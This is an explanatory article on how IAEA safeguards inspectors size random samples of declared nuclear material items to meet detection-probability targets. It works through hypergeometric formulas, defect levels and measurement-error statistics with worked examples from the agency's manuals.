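# Sampling plans that size nuclear inspections to a detection probability target

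## What inspectors sample and what they must be able to detect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks, called safeguards, on whether states keep their promises to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Most of these checks follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, in which every member state without nuclear weapons agrees to inspection of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. A single fuel plant can hold tens of thousands of containers, so inspectors measure a random sample of them. A sampling plan calculates the sample size from how much missing material the inspectors must be able to detect and how likely they must be to detect it.

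### Why there is a list to sample from

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for treaty members without nuclear weapons, must run a national accounting system for nuclear material. IAEA (2002), the 2001 edition of the agency's safeguards glossary, lists the system's required parts, including measurements of all material received, produced, shipped and lost, and procedures for taking a physical inventory. The operator of each facility keeps the records. The state uses them to prepare reports for the agency and, after each physical inventory, attaches a list of the material present. States have their own reason to cooperate. IAEA (1985), a booklet on safeguards in practice, compares the agency to an international auditor whose findings help to dispel distrust among states, and notes that states conclude these agreements on their own initiative.

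Inspectors need a list that gives each container its own entry and declared content, because a plant-wide total can hide a removal. IAEA (1982), a statistical manual for inspection planning, gives a small example. A plant starts the period with 1,000 units of material, receives 500 and ships 800, so 700 should remain, but somebody removes 100. If the operator records the true remainder of 600, the accounts are 100 units short. If the operator records 700 instead, the accounts balance, and an inspector can find the gap between the records and the containers only by measuring the containers.

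An item is a separately identified object on the operator's list, such as a drum or a fuel assembly. Planners sort similar items into groups called strata and draw one random sample from each stratum. The items have to be similar because planners calculate as if each one held the stratum's average amount of nuclear material. In the manual's example of a uranium fuel plant, one stratum consists of 12,000 containers of feed material, each holding about 20 kg of uranium.

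The agreements do not let the agency settle the matter everywhere by measuring all 12,000. They require it to keep the number, intensity, duration and timing of routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. They also cap the inspection effort, for instance at 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor or a sealed store. According to the IAEA's 1985 booklet, the caps for all the activities under safeguards in 1982 totaled about 43,000 inspector-days, and the agency and the states had agreed on about a quarter of that.

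### How much missing material counts

The model text for comprehensive agreements gives the technical objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, whether for weapons or for unknown purposes. The agency had to put a figure on "significant", and the current edition of its glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (IAEA, 2022). The figure allows for losses during conversion and manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass.

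| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 t |

For enriched uranium, inspectors count only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. To get 75 kg of it from reactor fuel enriched to 5%, a diverter would have to take 1,500 kg of uranium.

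These values are old, and the IAEA printed the same 8, 25 and 75 kg in volume 22 of its bulletin. They are also disputed. A table in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives much lower figures for a one-kiloton weapon: 3 kg of plutonium or 8 kg of highly enriched uranium at a low level of technical skill, and 1 kg or 2.5 kg at a high one. Someone who needs only 3 kg of plutonium has fewer containers to falsify, so a sample sized to detect the loss of 8 kg is less likely to include one of them. In 1985 the IAEA itself described its values, along with its other detection parameters, as products of "technico-political judgement and consensus".

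A plan's goal amount, M, is the amount of diverted material it must be able to detect. The IAEA's manual treats M as an input fixed by outside considerations. M is normally one significant quantity at facilities that handle intact items. It can be larger at plants that process loose powder or liquid, because measurement errors there may hide a smaller loss. Dividing M by the average content of an item gives the smallest number of items that a diverter has to falsify. For the 12,000 containers of feed, with M at 1,500 kg of uranium and 20 kg in each container, a diverter has to falsify at least 75.

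### Planning against someone who falsifies the records

A defect is an item whose actual content differs from its declared content by more than measurement error can explain. Defects range from empty containers to ones that hold very slightly less than declared, and detecting the small defects requires better instruments.

Inspectors look for defects in two ways. In attributes inspection, they classify each sampled item as defective or not defective. The crudest test in the 1982 manual is tipping a container to feel whether its weight is roughly right. In variables inspection, they measure an amount on a continuous scale, for example by weighing a container and having a laboratory analyze some of the contents. They can then test each difference from the declared value separately or add up the differences over many items. The distinction depends on how inspectors use the result, not on the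 quality of the instrument. When they use a precise measurement only for a yes-or-no verdict, the agency calls it a variables inspection "in the attributes mode".

Wrong entries in the records are usually innocent mistakes, such as a miscopied number. The IAEA's planners nevertheless assume that every false entry is a deliberate attempt to hide a diversion, made in the way most favorable to the diverter, because a plan is credible only if it works in the worst case. The 1985 booklet compares this to airport security, where screeners treat any bag as if it might contain something forbidden, without suspecting the passenger.

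The calculation depends on this assumption. Each falsified item is one more that the sample might include, so a diverter wants to falsify as few as possible and takes as much as possible from each. In the feed stratum, this means emptying 75 containers rather than half-emptying 150. A crude test might miss half-empty containers, so the planners calculate a second sample for the more precise instrument. The diverter does not know which containers the inspectors will pick, so the planners choose a sample large enough that it will probably include at least one of the 75.

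Under the manual's rule, a single defect in the sample counts as detection. The rule is meant to keep samples small, since inspectors who needed two defects before they could act would have to measure more items to reach the same probability. A single clerical error also counts, so "detection" here means only that the inspectors have found something that somebody has to explain.

One container of feed holds 20 kg of uranium, far less than 1,500 kg, so inspectors who find a defect have to work out whether it is a stray mistake or one of many. The IAEA's manual describes three options. Inspectors could check every item in the stratum and correct the records, which the manual describes as generally not possible. They could let the operator put the data in order, then come back themselves soon for another inspection. Or they could estimate how many defects the whole stratum contains and how these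 affect the plant's material balance, which the manual describes as the most likely course. The IAEA's 2022 glossary adds a follow-up sampling plan, an extra sample that planners calculate after the first has revealed a defect.

If the operator can explain the discrepancy, the matter ends there. If not, the agency may determine that declared material is missing. It classifies any discrepancy of one significant quantity or more as a possible anomaly, a condition that might result from diversion. The agency's Director General reports suspected non-compliance to its Board of Governors. If the Board finds that there is a case to answer, it informs the member states and the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly.

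### How likely detection has to be

The detection probability is the chance that the inspection finds at least one falsified item when the goal amount is missing. It is usually written 1−β, where β is the chance that the inspection finds none. To find a falsified item, inspectors must include it in the sample, and the measurement must expose the falsification. The basic sample-size formula accounts only for the chance of sampling a falsified item, and the IAEA warns in its 2022 glossary that the achieved probability can be lower than planned when the measurement is fallible.

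The agency's detection probability targets have changed over time. The worked examples in the 1982 manual use 95%, both for low-enriched uranium and for powder containing plutonium. The 1985 booklet gives 90 to 95% for material accountancy in general, with a false alarm probability under 5%. By the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA was using two levels, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". The 2022 edition lists three common levels: 90% for high, 50% for medium and 20% for low. As an example of how intensively inspectors might check fresh reactor fuel, it gives a count of the items plus a 50% chance of detecting items that are missing all or most of their material.

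These levels are options to choose from, with no fixed probability for each material. The agency now writes a separate internal safeguards approach for each state, which can set the required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. Time limits do vary by material in the published goals. In the 2001 edition, they are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials once irradiated, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. The one-month limit is still in use; the agency cited it to Iran in July 2025, when verification of the country's highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, 2025).

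A target of 20% looks weak, since a diverter who removed the goal amount would escape that inspection four times out of five. The justification is that the risk of exposure may deter a state from trying. But the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", so nobody can say how much a 20% chance of detection deters diversion.

### What a clean inspection proves

A detection probability of 90% means that if material is missing, inspectors have a 90% chance of finding out. It is not the chance that no material is missing after a clean inspection, which also depends on how likely diversion was before the inspection.

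Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 similar stores, and the goal amount is missing from 100 of them. With a 90% plan, they find a defect in 90 of the 100 and miss the other 10. If we ignore false alarms, the 900 stores with nothing missing also come out clean, so 10 of the 910 clean results are wrong, or 1.1%. With a 20% plan, the inspectors miss 80 of the 100, so 80 of the 980 clean results are wrong, or 8.2%. That is only slightly better than the 10% they could have assumed without inspecting. The share of wrong results depends just as much on how many stores are missing material to begin with. If 500 were, even the 90% plan would leave 50 wrong results among 550 clean ones, or about 9%.

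The 1985 booklet omits this step. In it, the IAEA reasons that if thorough checks find no unexplained anomaly, one may conclude "with a high level of confidence" that no diversion took place. This is reasonable if, as the booklet assumes, the risk of diversion in any country is low but not zero. But much of the confidence then comes from that assumption, which a reader who suspects a particular state has no reason to accept.

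### What no sample of the list can find

Every figure so far concerns items that the operator has declared. If a state keeps uranium in a warehouse that appears on no list, the listed items may all match their descriptions, and inspectors who measured every one would find no defect. The plan's probability of detecting the undeclared uranium is zero at any sample size. In the words of the IAEA's manual, "Material not made available for inspection is clearly not safeguarded."

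In 1985 the agency regarded this as a legal limit as well as a statistical one. Its booklet states that its Statute did not allow it to search for clandestine nuclear activity, and that it could only check whether material was flowing between the facilities open to it and others that might exist. This changed in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive agreements. IAEA (2014), a report to the Board of Governors, distinguishes the correctness of a state's declarations from their completeness and lists three separate objectives: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Sampling from the list serves the first objective. For the third, the agency relies on other means, such as evaluating all the information it has about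 a state, using the wider access that many states grant under an additional protocol, and carrying out special inspections when the information a state provides is inadequate.

Iran shows both ways a list can fail. The IAEA concluded that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three locations that were part of a structured program lasting until the early 2000s, and that it could not determine whether the material was still outside safeguards. Sampling Iran's declared inventory could not have answered that question. After the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the problem extended to material Iran had already declared. According to IAEA (2026), the agency reminded Iran in November 2025 that it had to report "without delay" on the affected facilities and associated material. Without such a report, inspectors have no current list to sample from.

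## Probability theory: how many items to check in one group

Planners can size the sample for one stratum from a current list of its items, which gives the number of items, N, and their average content, x. A diverter has to empty at least d = M/x items to remove the goal amount, M. Planners choose the number of items to check, n, so that the chance of picking none of the emptied ones is at most β.

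### The chance of missing every falsified item

An inspector opens three drums at random in a store of ten, two of which are empty. The first drum is full with probability 8/10. If it is, the second is full with probability 7/9, and if both are full, the third is full with probability 6/8. The chance that all three are full is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%, so the detection probability is about 53%.

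The fractions shrink because the inspector never opens the same drum twice. An inspector who picked from all ten drums each time would miss the empty ones with probability 0.8³, about 51%. Sampling without replacement misses them slightly less often because each full drum opened raises the chance that the next one is empty.

For a stock of any size, the same multiplication gives

P(no falsified item in the sample) = C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

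where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts all the samples the inspector could draw, and the numerator counts those with no falsified item in them. For the drums, these are 120 and 56. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric case, and the IAEA's 1982 manual starts from it. It holds if every set of n items is equally likely to be the sample and if the inspector recognizes a falsified item on checking it.

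This expression can't be solved algebraically for n, because n appears inside factorials. A computer can instead try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the miss probability falls to β. In *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* (2015), Wendelberger did this for Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and tabulated the sample sizes for stocks of up to 15,000 items. The IAEA's manual gives two approximations that a planner can compute on a pocket calculator.

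### Two formulas for the sample size

Both approximations come from calculating the same probability by following the falsified items instead of the inspected ones. The inspector misses everything if all d falsified items are among the N−n uninspected items. The first falsified item is among them with probability (N−n)/N, the second then with probability (N−n−1)/(N−1), and so on for d fractions. For the drums, the product is 7/10 × 6/9, which is again 47%. This form is useful because the number of fractions no longer depends on n.

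Each fraction has the form 1 − n/(N−j), where j runs from 0 to d−1. If d is small compared with N, the fractions are nearly equal, and a planner can replace all of them with the first, 1 − n/N. The miss probability is then (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β, taking the d-th root of both sides and writing M/x for d gives the IAEA's standard formula:

n = N(1 − β^(x/M))

The planner rounds the result up to the next whole number. The first fraction is the largest, so using it throughout overstates the chance of a miss and makes the sample slightly too big. The key factor predates the IAEA's use of it. *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling*, a report from Sandia Corporation in the United States, tabulates it for up to 11,000 defects.

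The second formula corrects most of the excess. The denominators in the d fractions run from N down to N−d+1, so their average is N − (d−1)/2. Putting this average in place of N gives

n = 0.5(1 − β^(x/M))(2N − M/x + 1)

For a whole number of defects, this version also errs only on the high side, though by less.

### Plutonium powder and uranium feed

The manual's plutonium example is a stratum of 360 containers of mixed oxide powder, a reactor fuel material, with an average of 0.375 kg of plutonium in each. The goal amount is 8 kg and β is 0.05. The calculation goes as follows:

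- M/x = 8/0.375 = 21.33 containers.
- β^(x/M) = 0.05^(0.375/8) = 0.8690, so the factor in brackets is 0.1310.
- The first formula gives 360 × 0.1310 = 47.16, which rounds up to 48 containers.
- The second gives 0.5 × 0.1310 × (720 − 21.33 + 1) = 45.83, which rounds up to 46.

For the exact calculation, d must be a whole number. Emptying 21 containers yields only 7.875 kg, so the diverter needs a 22nd. With 22 falsified containers among 360, a sample of 44 misses them all with probability 5.2% and a sample of 45 with probability 4.8%. The exact answer is therefore 45, three fewer than the first formula gives. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the gap never exceeds three in any case that matters for safeguards.

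Most of this gap comes from the fractional container. If the planner puts 22 into the first formula instead of 21.33, the result falls from 48 to 46, and the second formula then gives exactly 45. But checking the three extra containers does give some protection. A diverter who empties 21 containers needs only another 0.125 kg from the 22nd, a third of its content, and a crude test might not detect that loss. The inspectors would then have only 21 containers to find, and the exact sample size for 21 is 47. The manual's sample of 48 covers this case, whereas with 45 the miss probability would be about 5.6%.

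The uranium feed stratum has 12,000 containers of 20 kg each and a goal amount of 1,500 kg, so M/x is exactly 75. The first formula gives 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) = 469.87, which rounds up to 470 containers. The second formula and the exact calculation both give 469.

### When the approximations are safe

The manual allows the first formula when M/x − 1 is small relative to N, and warns that otherwise the sample will be larger than necessary. The first formula exceeds the second by (1 − β^(1/d))(d−1)/2, which is always less than half the natural logarithm of 1/β. At 95% detection, the excess is less than 1.5 items before rounding, whatever the size of the stock. A planner can usually ignore it unless each item needs an expensive laboratory analysis or the stock is very small.

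Suppose eight of the ten drums are empty and β is 0.05. The first formula gives a sample of four and the second gives three, but two drums are enough, because the probability that both are full is 2.2%. Four is too many because the store has only two full drums, so any three must include an empty one. A sample never needs to be larger than N−d+1.

The first formula is more misleading when used to calculate the miss probability of a completed inspection. For an inspector who opened two of those ten drums, it gives 0.8⁸, or 17%, nearly eight times the true figure. The manual warns of serious overestimates in this use and favors the second formula unless M/x is clearly small relative to N.

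The U.S. Department of Energy's technical standard for American nuclear sites, *Nuclear Materials Control and Accountability* (2011), sets stricter conditions for using the first formula. It calls the formula suitable if the sample has at least 30 items and if both the sample and the defects make up less than 10% of the stock. The plutonium example doesn't meet these conditions, since the sample of 48 is 13% of the 360 items, but the formula's result is only three items too high. When the number of defects is a whole number, breaking these conditions gives inspectors some extra work but doesn't lower the chance of detection.

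Some shortcuts lead inspectors to check too few items. Darby's *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits For Reliability* compared two methods that Sandia National Laboratories used to decide how many nuclear weapons to test for reliability. One of them gave samples that were too small, which made a practical difference for a small stockpile but not for a large one.

All these calculations also assume that every item contains x. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this is generally untrue to some extent. A diverter who empties the fullest containers needs fewer of them, so d is lower than assumed and the calculated sample is too small.

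### What makes a sample large

When d is large, the factor 1 − β^(1/d) is close to ln(1/β)/d, and the sample size is roughly

n ≈ (N/d) × ln(1/β)

The share of the stock that inspectors must check, n/N, therefore depends on the number of falsified items and the detection target, but hardly on the size of the stock. With 75 falsified items and a 95% target, inspectors must check about 4% of the containers whether the stock holds 12,000 or 100,000, so the number they check grows in proportion to the stock.

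Replacing d with M/x makes the sample size (Nx/M) × ln(1/β), where Nx is all the material in the stratum. The sample size therefore depends mainly on how many goal amounts the stratum contains, and hardly at all on the size of the containers. The feed stratum holds 240,000 kg of uranium, or 160 goal amounts, and 160 × 3.0 gives about 480 containers, close to the 470 from the full formula. Another stratum in the same plant has four times as many items, 47,760 of 5 kg each, but almost the same amount of uranium, and the manual's sample for it is 475. With smaller containers, a diverter has to falsify more of them, which offsets the larger number in the stratum.

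The shortcut gives too large a sample when a diverter needs only a few items. If five of 1,000 items are falsified, it gives a sample of 600 for a 95% detection target, while the exact answer is 450. The table shows exact sample sizes for a stock of 1,000 items. Its first three detection targets are the IAEA's low, medium and high levels.

| Falsified items among 1,000 | 20% detection | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
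|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 900 | 950 | 990 |
| 5 | 44 | 130 | 369 | 450 | 601 |
| 10 | 22 | 67 | 205 | 258 | 368 |
| 20 | 11 | 34 | 108 | 138 | 204 |
| 50 | 5 | 14 | 44 | 57 | 86 |
| 100 | 3 | 7 | 22 | 29 | 43 |

If a diverter needs only one item, random sampling saves almost nothing, because a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 95% of the stock. If the diverter needs 20, inspectors can check less than 15% of the stock and have the same chance of finding at least one of them. In *Statistical Sampling Plans for Prior Measurement Verification*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Piepel and Brouns (1982) similarly found that sampling compares well with checking everything when many containers are defective and the measurements are good at detecting the defects.

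They also found diminishing returns from larger samples, which follow from the logarithm in the shortcut. Raising the detection probability from 90% to 95% halves the miss probability β, and raising it from 95% to 99% cuts β to a fifth, so ln(1/β) rises from 2.3 to 3.0 and then to 4.6. For the uranium feed, the corresponding samples are 363, 470 and 715 containers. The first increase requires 107 more containers, or about 21 per percentage point, and the second requires 245 more, or about 61 per point.

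A 99% plan needs roughly twice the sample of a 90% plan because it is like carrying out the 90% inspection twice. Each inspection misses one time in ten, so both miss one time in a hundred. The IAEA's low level of 20% requires checking only 36 containers of feed, a tenth as many as the high level. An agency with a fixed number of inspector-days could cover many more strata at the low level, but the check on each would be much weaker.

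### Plans sized to a percentage of items

The plans so far derive d from an amount of material. When an operator checks a sample during a physical inventory, the U.S. Department of Energy instead sets d as a percentage of the items. Its 2011 standard sets a target of 95% confidence of finding a defect if 3% of the items are defective in Category I, which covers the material most useful for a weapon, 5% in Category II, or 10% in Categories III and IV. The standard was guidance, but the department's order *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023) now contains the same percentages. A site that wants to use other values has to justify them and obtain approval.

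Under a percentage plan, the number of defects d grows in proportion to the stock size N, so N/d is constant and the sample size levels off. In Wendelberger's exact tables, it reaches 99 items for the 3% level, 59 for 5% and 29 for 10%, and these figures hold for stocks of up to ten million. In a very large stock with 3% defects, each pick has a 97% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 99 picks are sound is 0.97^99, or just under 0.05. The standard works through a case of 1,000 items with 100 defects and gets a sample of 30 from the first formula, while the exact figure is 29.

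Small stocks are harder to plan for because a fixed defect rate may not give a whole number of items. A site with 100 Category I items and a 3% defect rate has three defects, and inspectors must check 63 items to have 95% confidence of finding at least one. With 78 items, the same rate gives 2.34 defects, which is impossible. Wendelberger instead assumes two defects with 66% probability and three with 34%, which gives a sample of 58. The result depends heavily on this choice, since the exact sample is 61 for two defects and 49 for three. In stocks of this size, the treatment of fractions matters more than the choice between the IAEA's two formulas.

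Applied to the manual's two strata, the 3% rule gives very different protection from a plan based on M:

| | Plutonium powder | Uranium feed |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the stratum | 360 | 12,000 |
| Material in 3% of the items | 4 kg | 7,200 kg |
| Goal amount | 8 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Sample under the 3% rule | 87 | 98 |
| Chance that this sample detects the loss of the goal amount | 99.8% | 46% |
| Sample for 95% detection of the goal amount (first formula) | 48 | 470 |

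For the plutonium, the percentage rule is stricter and nearly doubles the work. For the uranium, a site could truthfully report 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of its containers were defective, even though the sample would more likely than not miss the loss of a significant quantity. The two kinds of plan agree when the stratum holds about 33 goal amounts, or 267 kg of plutonium, because 3% of the stock then equals one goal amount. Above that, the percentage rule gives less protection against the loss of one goal amount, and the protection keeps falling as the stock grows.

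The American rule can still be reasonable, because it governs an operator's inventory of its own site, where guards, radiation detectors at the exits and a two-person rule also protect the material from theft. An IAEA inspector has to allow for the possibility that the operator is the one diverting material. American practice also uses amounts as well as percentages. For the more frequent checks that items are still in place, the 2011 standard aims to detect the loss of items that add up to a significant quantity, and managers approve the value of d. The goals that Piepel and Brouns worked from were also amounts. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force had recommended in 1978 that plants be able to detect the loss of five "formula kilograms", a unit that gives plutonium and uranium-233 more weight than uranium-235.

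## Large, medium and small falsifications and the measurements that catch them

The sample of 470 uranium feed containers is sized to detect a diverter who empties 75 of the 12,000 containers. A diverter could instead take a little from several hundred containers, or a trace from all of them, and leave each one close to its declared weight. Planners calculate separate sample sizes to detect these smaller losses per container.

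### Three sizes of defect

The IAEA's 2022 glossary distinguishes three levels of defect. An item with a gross defect is missing all or most of its declared material. An item with a partial defect still contains some fraction of it, and an item with a bias defect is missing only a small fraction. The glossary gives no percentages for the boundaries. The IAEA's 1982 manual mostly calls the three levels large, medium and small, and its boundaries depend on the instruments. A medium defect is too small for a crude test to detect but large enough for a precise measurement to detect. Inspectors combine the results of many precise measurements to find small defects.

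The trade journal NEI Magazine gives typical accuracies for the better methods. For partial defects, inspectors may weigh items or use non-destructive assay, such as counting the neutrons an item emits, with an uncertainty of 1–10%. For bias defects, they take samples for physical and chemical analysis (destructive assay), with an uncertainty of 0.1–1%. The IAEA also publishes target accuracies in *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

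Similar instruments can suit different defects. Inspectors check spent reactor fuel in storage pools with viewers that detect Cherenkov light, a glow that irradiated fuel produces in water. According to *Bulletin 58* (2019) of the European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA), the IAEA has approved one viewer, the ICVD, only for deciding whether an object is irradiated fuel, and another, the digital DCVD, for detecting partial defects as well.

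### Sizing the sample for medium defects

The IAEA's manual describes the crude test by a single number, γ, the smallest missing fraction that the test reliably detects. Planners assume that the test detects every loss above γ and none below it. For tipping a container, the manual suggests a γ of 0.5, since an inspector would notice if more than half the content were missing. For an instrument that gives a reading, planners might set γ at four times the relative standard deviation of the difference between the operator's and the inspector's values, so a standard deviation of 5% gives a γ of 0.2.

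To get past the crude test, a diverter takes just under γx from each container, where x is the average content, and so has to falsify about M/(γx) containers to remove the goal amount M. Using this number of defects in the standard formula gives the sample size for the precise measurement:

n = N(1 − β^(γx/M))

For the uranium feed with a γ of 0.2, the diverter can take up to 4 kg from each 20 kg container, so has to falsify 1,500/4 = 375 of them. The sample size is 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/375)) = 95.48, which rounds up to 96. The plan for this stratum therefore has 470 crude checks and 96 precise measurements.

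The precise sample is smaller because the diverter has to falsify five times as many containers, so each container inspectors pick is five times as likely to be falsified. When the number of defects is large, the precise sample is roughly γ times the crude one, which here is 0.2 × 470 = 94. But each measurement has to be able to detect a loss of 4 kg or less.

The table shows a diverter's options for removing 1,500 kg, assuming that the precise measurement exposes all four kinds of loss.

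| Taken from each container | Containers to falsify | Chance that 470 crude checks find none | Chance that 96 precise measurements find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 kg | 75 | 5% | 55% |
| 10 kg | 150 | 0.2% | 30% |
| Just under 4 kg | 375 | 100% | 5% |
| 2 kg | 750 | 100% | 0.2% |

The diverter does best by emptying containers or by taking just under 4 kg from each. Taking 10 kg from each instead of emptying them means falsifying more containers, which gives the crude test more to detect. Taking 2 kg instead of just under 4 kg likewise gives the precise measurement more falsified containers to detect.

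Mixing the two best options doesn't help the diverter either. Suppose the diverter removes 900 kg by emptying 45 containers and 600 kg by taking 4 kg from each of 150 others. The crude sample misses the empty containers with probability 0.05^0.6, or 17%, and the precise sample misses the partial removals with probability 0.05^0.4, or 30%. The probability that both miss is 5%, the same as before. This result holds only if planners use the same β for both samples. If they allow a β of 50% for the crude checks to save time, a diverter will choose to empty containers.

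A better crude test also reduces the laboratory work. If inspectors only tip the feed containers, γ is 0.5 and they need 238 precise measurements instead of 96. When planners are unsure of γ, the manual advises them to choose a high value, which makes the precise sample larger than necessary rather than too small.

For the 360 containers of plutonium powder, the manual uses a γ of 0.04, and the formula gives 2.02, which rounds up to three precise measurements. Taking just under 4% from all 360 containers would yield 5.4 kg of plutonium, so a diverter couldn't remove the 8 kg goal amount from this stratum by medium falsifications alone. The manual recommends at least three precise measurements per stratum anyway, because a single comparison gives little information.

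### Adding up small differences

A diverter can also keep each falsification within the error of the precise measurement. The manual's uranium plant contains 502,400 kg of uranium across seven strata, so misstating every entry by 0.3% is enough to hide the loss of 1,500 kg. For a 20 kg container, that is 60 g, which could be an ordinary laboratory error. But chance errors go in both directions, while the falsifications all hide a loss, so the falsifications show up more clearly in a total than in any one measurement.

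For one stratum, inspectors calculate the total as the D statistic:

D = N × (average of operator's value − inspector's value)

Multiplying the average difference in the sampled items by N gives D for the whole stratum. If inspectors measure 50 feed containers and find an average of 60 g less than declared, D is 12,000 × 0.06 = 720 kg. For a whole plant, planners add up the D values of its strata, with opposite signs for material entering and leaving the account, because a diverter gains by understating receipts but by overstating shipments or the closing stock.

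Multiplying by N also magnifies measurement errors. If the inspectors' scale reads 10 g low every time, D is 120 kg even when nothing is missing. Weighing more containers on the same scale doesn't help, because this is a systematic error, one that stays the same over a series of measurements. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next and tend to cancel out in the average. If R is the random error in D from measuring a single item and S is the systematic error in D, both as standard deviations, the variance of D after n measurements is

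σD² = R²/n + S²

*The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) uses an example of 200 items that each contain about 1 kg of plutonium. The operator's and inspector's combined errors are about 5.1% random and 0.51% systematic, so R is 10.2 kg and S is 1.02 kg. With 22 measurements, σD is 2.4 kg. Measuring all 200 items reduces it to 1.2 kg, and repeat measurements cannot reduce it below 1.02 kg.

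### False alarms and the sample size

D is almost never exactly zero, so inspectors need a threshold above which they treat it as a sign of diversion. The false alarm probability, α, is the chance that D exceeds the threshold when nothing is missing. For normally distributed errors, an α of 5% puts the threshold at 1.645σD. If the goal amount, M, is missing, D varies around M instead of zero, and it exceeds the threshold 95% of the time only if M is at least 1.645σD above the threshold. M must therefore be at least 3.29σD, so σD can be no more than M/3.29. For 8 kg of plutonium that limit is 2.43 kg, which is why Burr and colleagues' calculation requires 22 measurements.

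The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false alarm probability, which would raise the threshold to 2.33σD. With the same 22 measurements, the detection probability would then fall from about 95% to about 84%, and inspectors would need 35 measurements to restore it.

Tests on single items can also cause false alarms, because measurement error can make a sound item look defective. The IAEA's manual gives the probability of a false alarm as zero, on the grounds that a sample can't contain a defect if the stratum has none, but that is true only if such errors never occur. Burr and colleagues describe an item test with a threshold of about three standard deviations, which a sound item exceeds by chance about once in 740 measurements. If the errors are independent, 96 sound items have a 12% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 470 have a 47% chance. Raising the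 threshold to four standard deviations cuts the 47% to 1.5%, but larger losses can then go undetected.

For D, setting σD equal to M/3.29 and solving for n gives

n = (R/S)² / ((M/S)²/10.8 − 1)

The important quantity is M/S, the goal amount divided by the systematic error, which is 7.8 in the plutonium example. If M/S were 5 and R/S stayed the same, inspectors would need 77 measurements, and at 4 they would need about 210, more than the number of items in the stock. As M/S falls toward 3.29, the required sample size grows without limit. Below 3.29, the formula gives a negative number, which means no sample is large enough.

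The manual works through two plants, with a target of 95% detection and 5% false alarms:

| | Burr and colleagues' plutonium stock | Uranium fuel plant | Mixed oxide fuel plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal amount M | 8 kg plutonium | 1,500 kg uranium | 8 kg plutonium |
| Random error from one measurement, R | 10.2 kg | 1,390 kg | 24.1 kg |
| Systematic error, S | 1.02 kg | 296 kg | 4.92 kg |
| M/S | 7.8 | 5.07 | 1.63 |
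| Precise measurements needed | 22 | 40 | No number is enough |

For the uranium plant, the formula above gives 17 measurements. The IAEA's planners get 39 because they allow the random variance to be four times as high when material is missing. If a diverter falsifies only some items, or falsifies them by different amounts, D varies more because it also depends on which items the inspectors pick. The manual regards a factor of four as a reasonable upper bound, so the sample is probably larger than necessary. Rounding the number for each stratum raises the total to 40.

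In the mixed oxide plant, the goal amount is less than twice the systematic error, so even very large samples give a detection probability of only about 50%. The manual sets the number of measurements "somewhat arbitrarily" at 240, which gives a probability slightly above 50%. To do much better, inspectors would need methods with a smaller systematic error.

The calculation also depends on how well planners know the measurement errors, which they estimate from earlier inspections. Burr and colleagues simulated these estimates for their plutonium stock, where the correct sample size is 22. The calculated size was typically off by about 13 when planners had data from two earlier inspections of two measurements each, and still off by about six with the longest measurement histories simulated. A planner with little data could therefore fall well short of the intended detection probability without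 knowing it.

### Putting the measurements into one plan

The manual's plan uses the same precise measurements to find medium defects and to calculate D, so inspectors use the larger of the two sample sizes in each stratum. For the uranium feed, calculating D requires eight measurements and finding medium defects requires 96, so they make 96. If they made only eight and a diverter had taken just under 4 kg from each of 375 containers, there would be a 78% chance that the sample included none of those containers. In the plant's small strata, calculating D usually requires more measurements than finding medium defects.

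A diverter can also remove material without falsifying anything and leave the accounts short. Accountants call this shortage material unaccounted for, or MUF, and measurement errors can hide it. In the manual's example of 100 missing units, the operator could also hide only half the loss by overstating the shipments by 20 and the closing stock by 30. The accounts are then 50 units short, and the inspectors' measurements show the other 50. The manual therefore recommends adding the two amounts and testing the total, which it writes as MUF − D because D is negative here.

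When planners consider all these routes together, the protection is slightly weaker than the 95% target for each part. For the uranium plant, the IAEA calculates a maximum miss probability of 7% when inspectors combine the item tests with the test on MUF − D. The diverter reaches that maximum by hiding 1,050 kg through large and medium falsifications and removing the other 450 kg without falsifying any records. If inspectors test D and MUF separately, the maximum is at least 9.5%. In the mixed oxide plant, the systematic error is so large that a diverter does best against the combined test by falsifying nothing, and escapes detection 59% of the time.

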